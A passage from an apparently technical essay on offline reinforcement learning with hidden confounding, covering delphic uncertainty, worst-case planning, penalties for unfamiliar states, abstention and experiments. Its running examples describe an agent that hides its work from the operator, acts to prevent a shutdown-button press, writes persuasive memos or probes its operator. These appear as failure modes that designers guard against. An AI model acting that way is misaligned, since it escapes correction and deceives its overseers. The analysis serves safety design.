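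We can't determine Γ from the log, but recorded variables give some idea of what is plausible. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) studies treatment decisions in intensive care. It uses a slightly different measure, the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same treatment for patients who differ only in a hidden variable. The ratio would have been 48 if the records had omitted age, and 3.4 if they had omitted an orthopaedic diagnosis. A limit of 2 would be hard to defend for decisions like these.

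*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends trusting an evaluation if the range is narrow and collecting more data if it is wide. The range is usually wide for plans with many steps. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), if hidden confounding can act at every decision, the bounds widen exponentially with the number of steps and provide little information beyond a handful of steps.

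### Disagreement among models that fit equally well

Pace and colleagues take a different approach, training several models that all fit the records and measuring how much their answers differ. They divide the uncertainty about an action's value into three parts:

- **Aleatoric uncertainty** comes from chance in the environment.
- **Epistemic uncertainty** comes from having too few records.
- **Delphic uncertainty** comes from the existence of several "compatible worlds", which produce the same records but give different values to a new policy.

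More records reduce the epistemic part but not the delphic part. The two factories are compatible worlds in this sense. With equal weights, fast again has the higher mean, 0.72 against 0.66, but its variance is 0.0144, compared with 0.0016 for slow. The method subtracts λ times the variance from each action's value, where the designers choose λ. Here, the planner switches from fast to slow once λ exceeds about 4.7.

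Pace and colleagues build compatible worlds by giving each model its own hidden variable. The model infers this variable from a recorded sequence and uses it to predict both the past policy's actions and their value. The models differ in architecture and in their prior for the hidden variable. An ordinary ensemble without hidden variables would not reveal the problem, because with enough data every member would predict 0.84 for fast.

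The first test of delphic uncertainty used simulated sepsis patients whose records omitted their diabetic status. The uncertainty grew with the strength of the confounding, did not shrink with more data, and was highest for the one treatment whose effect depended on diabetes.

They then used records of more than 33,000 intensive care stays and hid some of the recorded variables from the learner. With 14 variables hidden, their method had an estimated score of 62.2, compared with 59.3 for the standard cautious method it builds on and 59.6 for imitating the doctors. With nothing hidden, it scored 67.6 and the standard method 68.2, a difference within the margin of error. The estimates corrected for the variables the researchers had hidden, but could not correct for anything the hospital never recorded. Six clinicians who compared treatments without knowing their source also supported the method.

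The weakness of this method is that Pace and colleagues train only a few models, which can't represent every world compatible with the records, and models with similar architectures may share a mistake. Large disagreement among the models is evidence that the records don't determine the answer, but agreement doesn't show that they do.

### Why searching finds the model's errors

A planner that compares many actions tends to choose one whose value the network overestimates. Suppose every action has a true success rate of 0.70 and the network's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest prediction will be about 0.78 among 10 actions, 0.83 among 100 and 0.86 among 1,000.

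The planner loses nothing if all the actions are equally good. But prediction errors are usually larger for actions with few records. Suppose the network's predictions are almost exact for ten common actions that succeed 70% of the time. For 100 rare actions that succeed 55% of the time, its errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest prediction among the rare actions will be about 80%, so the planner will choose that action and succeed 55% of the time instead of 70%.

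*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) shows the effect close to recorded actions. For 10,000 recorded steps in each environment, the researchers searched for nearby actions that, according to the model, matched the recorded outcome better than the action that had produced it. When they executed such alternatives from the restored state, the outcomes differed on average from the recorded ones in all four environments tested.

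Searching over many methods can also defeat the surgery. In the hidden-work example, hiding is worthwhile in the planning world if the network predicts more than about 4.7 units for hidden work that the operator stops, when the true value is 0. Suppose the prediction for each way of hiding has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. Any one method then has a 1% chance of passing the threshold, but if the agent can choose among 100 methods, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. A network that did well in a test of randomly chosen methods could therefore still lead the agent to hide its work.

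### Four ways to choose when the answer stays open

The planner can assume the worst, use only what the records cover, decline to choose, or ask for an experiment. The table applies each response to three cases. In the fixed-stop-rate column, hidden work that the operator stops might yield anything from 0 to 8 units, so hiding scores between 5.6 and 8, and open work scores 7. In the interlock-agent column, open work that continues after a press might yield anything from 0 to 10 units, so open work scores between 7 and 10, and hiding scores 8.

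| Response | Factory without the sensor | Planner with a fixed stop rate | Safety interlock agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| assume the worst | runs fast | works openly | hides its work |
| use only covered combinations | allows both speeds | works openly | hides its work |
| decline to choose | leaves the speed to the old policy | hands over the decision | hands over the decision |
| ask for an experiment | finds that slow is better | needs staged stops of hidden work | needs a simulator |

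**Worst-case choice** means taking the action with the highest lower bound. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) extends this to many steps. For each recorded step, the method gives the usual value to the action the demonstrator took. It assumes any other action would have earned the lowest possible reward and led to the worst next state.

The tests compared the worst-case learner with a standard one on twelve Atari games in which the demonstrator saw the whole screen and the learner saw only part of it. In Pong, the demonstrator hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so to a learner that couldn't see the opponent, central shots looked better than they were. The standard learner scored −20.8, close to the worst possible result, and the worst-case learner scored 21.0. Across the games, the standard learner averaged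 0.10 and the worst-case learner averaged 1.04, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the demonstrator's performance.

Pong suits this method because a player can win by following the ball, without seeing the opponent. In the factory, the same rule compares 0.42 with 0.31 and chooses the fast speed for every batch, although that speed is worse. The guarantee of at least 0.42 holds, but it doesn't show which speed is better. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) first uses additional variables to correct for confounding, then takes the worst case over the answers that are still statistically plausible. This protects against errors from small samples, but not against wrong causal assumptions. Averaging over plausible models, as in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), is less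 cautious, and the result depends on the weights given to the models.

How assuming the worst affects the surgery depends on which direction of error is dangerous. Assuming the worst about hidden work that the operator stops makes hiding unattractive, as the designers intended. The interlock agent doesn't know how well open work goes after a press. If it assumes the worst about that, a press looks bad, and the agent again has a reason to prevent one.

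Penalties for unfamiliar states have the same side effect. *UNIQ* (2026) describes MOPO, which lowers the reward in proportion to the disagreement within an ensemble, and a related method that puts an unlimited penalty on states far from the data. The real interlock agent never works after a press, so those states are unfamiliar. With an unlimited penalty, its planner would give up any amount of output to avoid a press. The builder could prevent this by calculating the penalty without using the button's state. Caution during training also may not last. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more cautious training on fixed data made language models exploit errors in their reward more when training continued on new data.

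**Restricting the planner to covered actions** reduces the errors that a search can find, but it doesn't help with confounding. The factory's log covers both speeds and is still confounded. If the planner edits the operator's input, the restriction has to check combinations of action and input. Hidden work may be common in the records, but hidden work that the operator stops is missing, so hiding is excluded only if combinations are checked. For the interlock agent, the same check excludes open work, because its planning world includes work after a press. The restriction also doesn't remove the past policy's bad habits, such as writing persuasive memos, because actions the old agent took often are covered.

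**Abstaining** means not acting unless the ranges are clear enough. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes systems that act only if the lower end of the range exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the factory can fall back on its old policy, whose success rate of 0.73 follows from the log without any causal assumptions, provided that the policy and its sensor are still in use.

Elsewhere the fallback may be a null action, which can be harmful mid-task, or a question to the operator. A question also influences the operator, so if the planner could score it like any other action, it might ask only when it expected a favourable answer. A fixed rule outside the planner therefore has to determine when the planner abstains.

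**Asking for an experiment** is the only response that changes what the builder knows. Suppose the two factories are equally likely. Running fast then has an expected success rate of 0.72, and knowing which factory it is would raise the rate to 0.77. A trial of 360 batches at random speeds has an expected success rate of 0.69, so it yields about 11 fewer successes than running fast would. If the trial shows which factory it is, the higher success rate makes up for that loss within about 220 further batches.

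A planner rewarded for information has a reason to experiment on its operator. For example, it could learn something by sending the persuasive memo, or by hiding some work to see whether anyone notices. Its request for an experiment could also persuade people. A fixed program should therefore choose the experiments from a list that people have approved, and the planner should earn no score for what the experiments reveal.
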